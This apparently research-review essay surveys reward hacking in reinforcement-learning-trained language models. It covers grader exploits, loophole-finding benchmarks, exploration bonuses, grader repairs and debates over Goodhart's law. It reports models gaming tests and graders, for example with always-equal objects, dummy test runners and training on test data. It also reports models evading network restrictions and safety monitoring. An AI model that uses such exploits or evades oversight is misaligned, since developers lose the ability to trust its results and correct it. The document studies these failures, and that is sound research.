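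The model may not have understood the exploit when it first used it. In one example, the model was already returning the always-equal object at step 40, and it described this in its reasoning as a valid solution. By step 140, it acknowledged in its reasoning on the same problem that the program didn't solve the task but would pass. Across the known hacks in the test set, the share that the model described as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, while the share it recognized as wrong rose from 11% to 74%. An early exploit may begin as a mistake that happens to earn reward, and the model then learns from the reward what the grader accepts. Deliberate use would come later, and could make the exploit spread faster.

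Beigi and colleagues tested whether this understanding contributed to hacking by removing directions in the model's internal activations that matched the three abilities. This lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding problems fell only from 61% to 59%. It also made the model fail more often at ordinary tasks with the flawed tests, so its effect was not limited to hacking.

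The model adapted when the grader changed. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes without telling the model. Within 60 steps, the remaining loophole accounted for 85% to 91% of hacks. The model's ability to explain that loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of it did, which suggests some understanding of the new grader. But reinforcement alone can shift a policy toward whichever known exploit still works, as it did when Lyu and colleagues blocked a winning pattern.

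Switching to an accurate grader reduced hacking from 40% to 3%, though the model could still recognize and explain the exploits as well as before. When the flawed grader returned after 80 steps, hacking became common again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The retained knowledge may have sped this up, but so would the 3% of rollouts that still hacked. At that rate, about 22% of groups of eight rollouts contain an exploit, so the flawed grader could reward exploits often from the start. Temporarily withholding reward for an exploit is therefore not the same as returning the policy to its original propensity to use it.

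### Loopholes in written rules

Code exploits depend on details of particular testing tools. Written rules are a useful comparison because their text contains most of the information a model needs to find a gap. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations as they stood before lawmakers, courts or companies closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those planted loopholes into invented worlds.

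The main policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and how outcomes would be scored, then wrote a plan. A second language model turned the plan into simulated actions and scored the result. After each successful exploit, a rule against it was added to the list in the policy's next prompt. Nobody told the policy to look for loopholes, but the list of closed ones was a strong hint that others existed.

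Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three search methods that used the same number of plans but did not change the model's weights. The table shows the share of known loopholes each method found.

| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Planted loopholes in invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling all the plans at once | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeated prompting with the list of closed loopholes | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
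| Evolutionary search over plans | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in real rules, but sampling the untrained model came within eight percentage points. The model could therefore already produce many of these exploits before any reward. In invented worlds, sampling alone did better than reinforcement learning. The model couldn't have read about those rules, so it must have worked out some loopholes from the text, perhaps by recognizing a familiar type of gap.

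With the real rules, it's harder to tell what the model worked out for itself. In an airline-ticket example, one plan matched nine of the ten known loopholes. It proposed "hidden city" ticketing, where a traveler books a cheaper connecting flight and leaves at the stopover. The plan used the trick's established name, so the model had almost certainly learned it from its training data.

A pharmaceutical-patent example raises the same problem. During training, the model first found a loophole that a 2003 US law had closed, then one that a 2013 Supreme Court decision had restricted, and later ones that Congress had only proposed closing. Liu and colleagues present the last group as evidence of novelty, but those proposals are public, so the model could have read about them along with the older reforms.

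Across the real rules, 12.8% of the distinct strategies found by reinforcement learning matched none of the loopholes the researchers had listed, compared with 32.6% in the invented worlds. The lists are incomplete, so a strategy missing from them isn't necessarily new to the model. It may also be impractical.

Exploration still mattered. In three of the real rule systems, making the policy's samples less varied reduced the share of loopholes found from 70% to 57%. Adding a KL penalty made little difference.

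### What models find without added knowledge

The experiments with examples, documents and prompts could exaggerate how easily models find exploits by themselves. The added material names an exploit, and the researchers choose environments where that exploit earns reward. Real training data might mention the same exploit once among many irrelevant techniques. The Institute also mixed no ordinary text with its documents during that stage of training.

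*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) provides the best evidence against dismissing the problem on these grounds. Yudelson and Ivanov trained the open models GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of coding environments without telling either model that exploits existed, and both learned to hack. GPT-OSS often wrote that it could cheat before doing so, while Kimi never said so openly. In the Institute's runs, by contrast, GPT-OSS 120B did not learn to hack even after training on documents about the loopholes.

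The training setup probably explains much of that difference. Yudelson and Ivanov ordered the environments to encourage exploration, used no KL penalty and offered many more kinds of exploit. A policy that finds an easy exploit in one environment can then try similar exploits in others. The Institute's GPT-OSS runs also had no KL penalty, so the lack of a penalty alone can't explain why one setup worked and the other didn't.

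Some exploits surprised the designers, who had varied how one environment ran its tests so that no single exploit would work on every problem. The models found one that did by replacing the program that ran the commands with a dummy that always reported success. This exploit had not become the most common by the end of training, but Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have with more steps.

This kind of discovery isn't reliable. Kimi started out less inclined to hack, was harder to train, and never found an exploit in one set of software-repair tasks where GPT-OSS did. Yudelson and Ivanov also say that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find hacks without documents or prompts. Together with EleutherAI's Qwen runs, this suggests that in practice models often need added knowledge to find exploits, although some models and environments don't require it.

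Even in these runs, both models had already trained on large amounts of text and code, which probably covered testing tools and ways to interfere with them. An experiment without added documents therefore still measures what a model finds using prior knowledge.

### Telling a new exploit from a recalled one

Two hacks by Claude Mythos Preview show how hard it is to tell whether a model discovered an exploit or remembered it. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for the model calls them novel because no earlier model had used them in the same evaluations. One task measured how fast the model could make a training program run. Claude noticed that the program called one function outside the timed part, so it moved the computation there and had the timed part only look up the stored result. In a forecasting task, Claude found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on that data.

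The general ideas behind both hacks are old. Training on the test data is a well-known error in machine learning, and Yudelson and Ivanov's list of exploits includes computing answers before a timer starts. Claude still had to find for itself an opportunity in the particular task, such as the function that the timer did not cover. An exploit can therefore combine a recalled tactic with a new discovery about the environment, and calling the whole exploit "novel" obscures which part was new.

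The cleanest test would be to train two copies of a model on data that differ only in whether they mention the tactic, then train both in the same reinforcement learning environment. If both copies found the exploit equally often, recall would not explain how they found it. The filtered runs in *Countdown-Code* made this comparison for fine-tuning data, but repeating the full pretraining of a frontier model would be far too expensive.

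Tests that take fewer resources are less conclusive. A developer can search the training data for descriptions of the exploit, but the search may miss descriptions that use different words. The developer can also ask the starting model to explain the exploit in another setting, though a capable model might work out the answer on the spot. A better approach is to give the model a newly written environment with an unfamiliar interface and place the flaw where only inspection or experiment would reveal it. If the model tests the grader, sees an unexpected pass and then changes its plan, the rollout is evidence that it discovered the exploit. If the model writes a correct exploit on the first attempt without inspecting anything, that suggests it recalled the exploit.

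Mythos Preview sometimes showed this kind of persistence in multi-step exploits. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts and found that in about 0.05% of episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions and download data that would shortcut the task. It succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes, which is a million times the rate at which blind trial and error would find the five-action exploit. Earlier reward during training may have contributed to that success rate, so it does not measure the starting model's propensity.

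How close a policy gets to its proxy optimum depends mainly on whether it finds exploits that nobody has described. Prior knowledge makes a well-documented exploit easy to sample, but it helps much less in finding a higher-reward flaw that exists in only one grader. Yudelson and Ivanov tested their trained models in a maze environment where the models could have searched the files, found the reward function and exploited it. The models rarely looked, though they succeeded when they did. They usually tried only the first exploit they came up with, even when it gave no reward.

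## Whether more compute and better exploration close the gap

A policy that tries only the first exploit it comes up with might find others if it trained for longer or searched more widely, but that would not necessarily bring it closer to its proxy optimum. More compute and better exploration can change how many exploits a policy finds, how often it uses them and how far its proxy reward falls short of the optimum, and these quantities can move in different directions. Suppose a grader gives 1 to any program that passes its tests, whether it solves the task or exploits the tests, and 0 to the rest.

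| Policy | Different exploits found | Rollouts that try an exploit | Expected proxy reward | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 60% of problems honestly and exploits the rest | 1 | 40% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Solves half honestly, uses exploits in 10% of rollouts, otherwise fails | 5 | 10% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Always tries an exploit that works 70% of the time | 1 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 |

How often a policy exploits the grader is a poor measure of how close it is to proxy-optimal. The first policy is proxy-optimal but exploits the grader in fewer than half its rollouts, while the third exploits it in every rollout and is still well short of the optimum.

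The shortfall can't be measured when the highest available score is unknown, and estimates of that score can be wrong even in tiny games. Çağatan and Zhao's estimate of the highest observed reward in Boat Race, about 50, is probably about twice the real maximum. They inferred it from the original 2017 games but shortened the episodes to 50 steps, and the untrained model that completed laps almost perfectly by the hidden score earned an observed reward of only 24. Their trained models scored about 22, which is less than half the estimate but probably close to the real maximum, so stepping back and forth over one arrow is close to proxy-optimal.

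### Larger models and longer training

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was the first systematic test of whether more powerful training leads to more reward hacking. Pan and his colleagues built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: highway traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but for five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward.

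For four of those five, true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size. In one traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true objective was a short commute. Smaller networks slowed the highway traffic slightly to let a car merge. Larger networks stopped the merging car, so the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute because the stopped car made no progress.

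In the same 2022 experiments, longer training in Riverraid first raised true reward and then lowered it, although neither of the game's proxies was among the five for which larger networks did harm. Giving the traffic policy finer control over acceleration lowered true reward while proxy reward stayed roughly constant. Behavior can therefore get worse without the policy getting measurably closer to the proxy optimum.

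Newer results on language models are less uniform. In Çağatan and Zhao's 2026 experiments, increasing model size from 7 to 14 billion parameters brought the policy close to the proxy optimum in Absent Supervisor but made no difference in Boat Race. Prior ability sometimes made exploration unnecessary. In Island Navigation, where the smaller models learned to drown quickly, GPT-4.1-mini scored 43.7 out of about 45 without training on the game.

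Changing the search method can matter as much as adding compute. In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter trained Atari-playing networks with an evolution strategy instead of ordinary reinforcement learning. At each step, the algorithm added random noise to a network's weights to make 798 variants, played a game with each, and shifted the weights in the direction of a weighted average of the noise from the best 50. A variant keeps its altered weights for a whole game, so the noise can produce a consistently different way of playing, whereas randomness in single actions tends to cancel out.

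In the game Qbert, this search found a scoring bug. After finishing the first level, the policy jumped between platforms in a seemingly random way. The game failed to move on to the next level, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million. Yet the same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in how many idle moves came first. Its average was about 263,000, some 700,000 points below what it would have scored by triggering the bug every time. The other two runs with the same settings found nothing worth nearly as much and averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

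The evolution strategy was not better at everything in 2018. In Seaquest, for example, most of its runs settled on diving to the sea floor and shooting until the oxygen ran out. In the 2026 SocioHack experiments, the best search method also depended on the task.

### Exploit rates after reinforcement learning

Current models have had far more reinforcement learning than those of 2022, so their exploit rates are another kind of evidence. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program. Each task had an honest solution as well as shortcuts, such as reading the grader's private files or inventing an intermediate result. Rules flagged exploits from the run logs, and a manual check of 100 runs found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

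DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6% of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two share an architecture and pretraining data, and the gap appeared in all four task families. Thaman nonetheless treats the comparison as an association. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so the models differ in more than the amount of reinforcement learning. The benchmark also did not include the pretrained model they both started from, so the comparison can't show whether reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's exploit rate, fine-tuning lowered V3's, or both.

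*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* offers somewhat better evidence, because it compares reasoning models with the earlier models they were trained from. Exploit rates rose by an average of 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Some of the increase may reflect skill more than inclination, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a task to cheat.

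Ability alone does not determine how often a model cheats. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, but only o3 exploited the standard versions.

| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
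| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The harder versions had the same loopholes, but honest solutions took more work, with the median number of tool calls rising from 12 to 23. Models therefore used the exploits more when solving the task honestly took more effort, with no extra training or exploration. The increase from zero for Opus 4.5 is too small to be significant by itself, but none of the 13 models exploited the harder versions less.

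More reasoning at the time of use has a weaker effect. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, all six models exploited more often at high reasoning effort than at low, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced exploitation. None of these rates measures how far a model falls short of proxy-optimal behavior, because the models had not trained on these tasks. In Thaman's benchmark, an honest solution also earns full credit, so a model could be proxy-optimal without ever cheating.

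### How exploration bonuses work

An exploration bonus adds reward for responses unlike those the policy has already produced. Tuyls and colleagues measure novelty using the model's own internal representations. They average the final-layer activations over all the tokens of a response to get a list of numbers, h, and then shorten the list by random projection. For a group of k rollouts on one prompt, the total reward of response i is

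r_i + β · h_iᵀ Σ⁻¹ h_i, where Σ = λI + Σ_j h_j h_jᵀ

Here r_i is the ordinary reward, β sets the size of the bonus, λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. The matrix Σ records which directions the group's representations already cover. Its inverse makes the bonus small for a response in a well-covered direction and large for a response in a direction the others don't cover.

For example, suppose seven of eight responses have the representation (1, 0) and the eighth has (0, 1). With λ = 0.1, and before multiplying by β, each of the seven gets a bonus of 1/7.1, or about 0.14, and the eighth gets 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Differently worded versions of one strategy may have almost the same representation, so this bonus can encourage new strategies where an entropy bonus might only encourage new wording.

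Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this bonus on mathematics problems. On the AIME 2024 contest, the model solved as many problems within 80 attempts as a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved within 256. Across three sets of problems, it needed 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer attempts to match GRPO's result at 256. The bonus also prevented the usual loss of pass@k at large k, but slightly lowered pass@k at small k. Responses from the model trained with the bonus were less probable under the starting model than GRPO's, which suggests that training did more than concentrate the model on answers it already favored.

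If the smallest of these gains carried over to an exploit with a propensity of one in a million, its chance of appearing in a run of 76,800 rollouts would rise from 7% to about 22%. With the largest gain, it would rise to about 64%. But even with the largest gain, an exploit with a propensity of one in a billion would almost certainly not appear.

Tuyls and colleagues also used the novelty measure without training, to choose a varied subset from a large pool of responses. This often halved the number of responses they had to check before finding a correct one. It helped most with strong models and hard questions, while the weakest models sometimes did worse. The model still had to generate the whole pool, so the method reduces grading but not sampling. It also can't select an exploit that the pool doesn't contain. High-temperature sampling, which makes unlikely tokens more common, worked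 poorly with this method, probably because the measure rates incoherent text as novel.

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) measures novelty differently. A small network learns to predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network from the language model's activations. Its predictions improve on familiar kinds of response, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar one. Because the predictor keeps learning, its error can reflect responses from earlier training steps, whereas the bonus used by Tuyls and colleagues compares only the rollouts in the current group.

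Rewarding novelty does not always help. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a search agent got a bonus when it retrieved a set of documents that no other rollout in the batch had retrieved. It became able to solve fewer new problems than an agent trained without the bonus. The starting model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem, so there may have been little to gain from more variety. An interruption also ended the bonus run after 700 of 1,000 steps, so the comparison is only suggestive.

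### Problems the model almost never solves

The newest methods target groups in which every rollout fails, since GRPO learns nothing from them. *LatentRevise* (2026) calls a prompt "zero-hit" when no sampled response passes, and tries to recover a training signal from the failed attempts. *ExTra* (2026) regenerates responses from a prefix (the opening part of a response) when a prompt's pass rate falls below one success per group. A good prefix can make a rare solution far more likely, much as the openings in EleutherAI's importance sampling made rare exploits easier to observe.

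Some of these problems are easier than they look. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that a model with a 5% success rate on a problem will almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts, yet eight rollouts will contain no success about 66% of the time. In its experiments, which used one run per method, restricting updates to problems with no success in eight rollouts improved pass@256. The simplest remedy for such problems is to sample more rollouts per group, but this also makes rare hacks more likely to appear, so hacking can start earlier.

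*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* also lists curricula as one of five families of exploration strategy. Starting with problems that the policy can already partly solve reduces the space it has to search later. A curriculum could likewise help a policy learn an easy exploit first and then apply it to harder tasks, as happened in *Sycophancy to subterfuge*.

### Why a novelty bonus does not distinguish exploits from solutions

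In a group of eight failures, ordinary GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. But if one failure is unusual and gets a slightly larger novelty bonus than the other seven, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.47 after dividing by the standard deviation, the same as a lone success would get, however small β is. The policy can then learn to produce unusual failures.

Several methods try to prevent this by giving the bonus only for correct answers. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) adds this restriction because diversity is much easier to achieve than correctness on hard problems, and it also reduces the bonus gradually during training. *ExTra* applies the same restriction. It also adds the bonus after normalization, so that novelty doesn't distort the advantage from the task reward.

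In practice, though, "correct" means accepted by the grader, so a successful exploit counts as correct. Suppose seven similar honest programs and one exploit all pass the tests. Ordinary GRPO gives all eight an advantage of zero, but adding a novelty bonus for accepted responses favors the exploit. An unusual honest solution would get the same benefit, so the bonus favors exploits only because they are rare. The bonus also fades as the exploit becomes common, and could then help preserve honest solutions. The policy will probably find more exploits without necessarily settling on any of them.

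There is little direct evidence on whether better exploration closes the gap. Tuyls and colleagues trained on mathematics with answer checking, as did *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*. Tuyls and colleagues leave to future work the problem of exploring without such reliable checks while also limiting reward hacking. Çağatan and Zhao used flawed rewards, but the exploration prompts and entropy bonuses they tried are much cruder than novelty bonuses. The SocioHack experiments come closest to testing how variety affects discovery, since the policy found fewer loopholes when its samples were less varied. It would be much more informative to train a policy with and without a novelty bonus on a grader with several known exploits, and to count how often each version discovers and uses them.

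### Reward hacking in production environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) reports the largest experiment on the use of known exploits. Anthropic deliberately trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real reinforcement learning environments that models had already hacked in training or that reviewers had found to be hackable. This selection removes much of the difficulty of finding exploits, so the experiment is better evidence of what happens once hacking earns reward than of how often a policy would find an exploit by itself.

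The model developed a strong tendency to pursue high scores, even through potentially harmful actions. In simulations, it attacked computer systems without authorization, interfered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so these tests do not show how often the model would do the same on real systems.

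A policy can show such behavior without always exploiting its grader. In an earlier Anthropic experiment on production coding environments, scores for misaligned behavior began rising on all six evaluations around when successful hacks passed 2% of episodes. The model trained on the 80 environments was also selective, and appeared aligned in evaluations without a clear grader.

One explanation is that reward reinforces the reasoning behind an exploit as well as the exploit. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it forms a picture of its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. A policy can learn this habit from a minority of episodes and apply it in a new environment where it has never sampled the relevant exploit. If a run had a million episodes and a third contained rewarded hacks, training would reinforce the habit more than 300,000 times. Most episodes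 could still be honest, because honest work often earns just as much. Severe misbehavior in a new environment is therefore evidence about how training generalized, not evidence that the policy had nearly maximized its training reward.

Anthropic also found reward hacking in a run that was meant to avoid it. In February 2026, it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model started writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to increase a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to an earlier checkpoint, which removed what the policy had learned in those three days, and changed the environments before continuing. This is more thorough than correcting the grader partway through a run. After that kind of correction, Beigi and colleagues' model could still resume hacking quickly.

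By that spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them and filter or fix their reward hacks and configuration errors. In April, it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and restored them only after repairs. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

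In September 2026, Anthropic stated that improving monitoring and reducing reward hacking become harder as models advance. Its August post supports this only in part, because the problems it describes came largely from the number of new environments, the need for human decisions and accumulated messy code. More capable models may also find subtler exploits, but the post does not measure how much each factor contributed.

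### Repairing environments and graders

Repairing a grader reduces both the discovery and the use of exploits. If developers close every exploit that scores higher than honest work, the proxy optimum becomes honest, at least in that environment. Partial repairs make a run less likely to find an exploit, even when they leave the optimum unchanged. Suppose a grader has ten exploits that all earn the same score, slightly above that of an honest solution, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of appearing in a given rollout. After developers fix nine of them, the highest available score is the same and the proxy-optimal policy uses the tenth. But the chance that a run of 76,800 rollouts contains any working exploit falls from over 99.9% to 54%.

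Thaman tested repairs that developers could make fairly easily, including stricter checks on submitted files, random variation in intermediate results, verification of each step and less access to the grader's files. Together they cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. Stricter evaluation boundaries alone reduced exploits by 41.5%, and restricting file access alone by 36.9%.

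These models did not train against the repaired environments, so the result shows how well the repairs blocked exploits the models already used. Further reinforcement learning might find the remaining exploits, as it found others after Lyu and colleagues blocked a winning pattern. But their most robust judge accepted almost no pattern, which suggests that a strong enough grader can leave few exploits for a short training run to find.

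Developers can also keep changing the reward before the policy adapts to it. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested this on fiction writing, where no automatic check can establish quality. With a fixed list of criteria, the reward from a language-model judge climbed almost to its maximum, but the stories did not improve consistently in separate comparisons. In their alternative, a frozen copy of the starting model compares pairs of stories on one criterion at a time. Every 100 steps, they add a criterion that gets half the total weight, and the older criteria share the other half equally.

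The model trained on changing criteria won about 75% of comparisons with its starting version by step 1,300, while training on a fixed list leveled off at 55% to 65%. Human readers preferred its stories over the starting model's in 70.5% of comparisons. Its outputs also stayed more varied, so changing the criteria seems to have helped exploration as well as limited reward hacking. But the fixed-list run also used a different form of scoring, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from changing the criteria. Changing the criteria also makes it harder to measure how close the model gets to proxy-optimal behavior, because the proxy optimum changes too.

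Fixing an exploit depends on someone noticing it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained models in four environments with deliberate flaws and found that ordinary performance scores sometimes stayed the same or improved as models learned to exploit the flaws. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning also persisted more than the same exploits learned by imitation. A developer who watches only the performance score could therefore miss the exploit and the need to undo its effects.

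### Which trend is stronger

Thaman's repairs cut the exploit rate by a factor of about eight. If they cut exposure during training by the same factor, a run eight times as long would cancel the benefit, even before reinforcement made the exploits more common. Runs can differ in length by much more than that. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run had about 70 times as many rollouts as each run by Lyu and colleagues. A novelty bonus that made rare exploits three times as likely would increase exposure further. Repairs could reduce exposure by more or less than this calculation assumes, because Thaman measured how often finished models used exploits, not exposure during training.

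The calculation doesn't account for repairs carrying over between training runs. Once developers remove an exploit, it stays removed in later runs, while each new policy has to find its exploits again unless its training data describe them. More exploration also gives monitors more examples of hacking to detect. However, Thaman expects diminishing returns from repairs as models get better at finding subtle exploits and harder tasks require more complicated graders.

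Released models provide some evidence that the combined effort can succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an exploit rate of 0.0% on Thaman's standard tasks, compared with 3.9% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's production models behaved much better than the model it deliberately trained to hack. Anthropic credits its work on training environments for much of this but reports that the work is getting harder. The sources lack consistent exploit counts across several generations of training, so they cannot establish whether discovery or repair is improving faster.

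Fixing exploits can widen the gap between a policy's reward and the highest possible reward. When developers close an exploit that a policy uses, the policy's reward falls immediately, but the highest possible reward stays the same if an undiscovered exploit would earn just as much. The policy is then safer and further from its proxy optimum. Developers would have to close the undiscovered exploits too before doing the task as intended earned the highest possible reward, and they have no complete list of those exploits.

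## What distance from the proxy optimum implies for arguments about Goodhart's law

Some arguments about AI risk never ask which exploits a policy will find. They go straight from the reward function to the behavior of the trained policy:

1. Training raises expected proxy reward.
2. With enough training, the policy's behavior approaches that of the proxy optimum.
3. The proxy optimum does badly on the intended objective, as Goodhart's law predicts.
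4. A policy trained for long enough will therefore do badly too, whatever goes on inside it.

If enough training turned any policy into the proxy optimum, as this argument claims, nobody would need to understand the network. A policy that reasons about how to solve a problem and one that reasons about how to pass the tests would eventually behave the same way.

### The convergence premise

Exploration limits are a reason to doubt the second step. Theorems that guarantee convergence to an optimal policy generally assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, and no language-model run comes close to that. Even a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's has only about a 5% chance of sampling an exploit with a propensity of one in 100 million. So a premise about unlimited training could be true but useless for predicting the outcome of any run that developers can afford.

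The premise also leaves a gap when training does reach the maximum reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an older experiment in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. During training this earned as much as looking for the coin would have, so the shortfall could be zero, but the two strategies lead to different behavior once someone moves the coin. Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) produced a similar failure in a language model with their "Alice" and "Bob" personas. A policy's internal workings therefore matter in new situations, even if the policy has converged in the ones it was trained on.

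### Turner's case

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that deep reinforcement learning won't generally produce reward optimizers, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He argues that reward only changes the network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations.

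In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the processing that led up to it, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. Suppose the robot later works out that it could change its own network by pressing the button. It has no reason to press it, because its training has so far strengthened only decisions about trash.

In response to the objection that training selects for high reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, selection for reward is also selection for reaching red objects. Turner adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue it above all, and that people, who probably learn partly by reinforcement, don't usually pursue reward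 above all either. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, considered the point about people weak evidence because human brains do a good deal more than search for behavior that earns reward, but he thought the argument from evolution was much stronger.

Turner argues that the convergence theorems don't apply to the agents designers actually build, because those agents don't try everything. Value iteration, a classic algorithm, keeps a table of how good each situation is and passes high values back to the situations that lead there. If a very rewarding drug exists on the other side of the world, the algorithm eventually sends the agent to get it, but only because it takes every situation into account. A real agent that tried everything once would soon destroy itself, so designers won't build one.

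In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO. These methods, which also include GRPO, adjust a policy directly from sampled outcomes, without a model of the environment. The essay also leaves open what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. This is a large gap, because the model's training data includes text about graders and rewards. The model can therefore reason about them from the first rollout, and training can reinforce that reasoning. Turner has since acknowledged this possibility.

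### Replies to Turner

The neuroscience and AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes replied that incomplete exploration is essential to the case. An agent that explored everything would eventually drop an anvil on its head, so designers will presumably let it be selective. If early training leaves the agent favoring task completion, and it foresees that some experience would change this, it may avoid that experience, as a person might refuse to try an addictive drug. A policy that influences its own exploration could therefore influence what it learns. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) consider this a possible failure mode for sufficiently capable language models.

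Alignment researcher Richard Ngo noted that incomplete exploration may leave an agent with goals other than reward even if the agent never uses foresight to decide what to avoid.

Christiano thought exploration mattered much less, because completing the task and earning reward differ even on ordinary sampled data unless developers take extraordinary care to make the reward perfect. Training can then favor reward over the task without the AI having to discover a rare behavior. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI trained on human feedback, which could almost always do slightly better by working out what would make the person give the highest rating.

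The growth law for the plain policy gradient supports Christiano's point. Suppose a policy already tailors its answers to the grader in 10% of rollouts, and doing so earns an extra 0.01 in reward. The tailoring spreads to half of all rollouts in about 1,300 time units. An exploit that appears in one in a million rollouts takes about a million time units to spread that far, even if it earns an extra 1. Small, frequent errors in the reward can therefore shape a policy long before large, rare ones do. Razin and colleagues found that such errors are also common in learned reward models.

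Byrnes answered that a small advantage in reward doesn't determine the outcome, because regularization and other details of the algorithm can favor a policy that earns slightly less. The size of this effect has to be measured case by case. Christiano's reply is a reason to doubt that a policy will learn the intended objective. It doesn't support the convergence premise, and Christiano accepted that gradient descent generally won't find optimal policies.

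Developers' choices could also lead to convergence. Developers compare algorithms partly by the reward each one reaches, so an algorithm that keeps getting stuck will lose out to one that doesn't. Novelty bonuses and the numerical fix that raised Khatri and colleagues' ceiling are examples of this pressure. But developers can't select an algorithm for finding an exploit that no run has found, and once a run does find it, they may repair the grader instead.

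### Planning without sampling

Turner thought that an agent that had earned reward for raspberries might avoid a more rewarding blueberry to keep its existing preferences. The commenter jacob_cannell objected that an agent able to foresee how an experience would change it must already have a model of its environment, and that a model-based agent would predict the higher reward and go for the blueberry. jacob_cannell bet that EfficientZero, an existing model-based system, would do the same. Neither reported an experiment.

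Planning weakens the sampling limit. A coding agent with a model of its environment can predict that replacing a test file will earn full marks, even if it has never replaced one. Turner's restriction to model-free training does not exclude such planning, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that plans. A language model that considers several plans in its written reasoning before acting already does something similar, and it may first try an exploit much sooner than it would through random variation.

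But the planner's predictions about untried actions can be wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a learned model exploitable if some pair of policies ranks in one order under the model and in the opposite order in the real environment. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies. A planner might pursue an exploit that works only in its own predictions, or reject one that would work in reality. Better planning then brings it closer to its model's optimum, which may be far from the real proxy optimum. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which such reversals stay below a chosen size, so short plans are safer in this respect.

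### Evidence that training increases attention to the grader

Højmark and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model's behavior depend on what it believes its grader wants. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in Python, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. They then measured

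grader gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second

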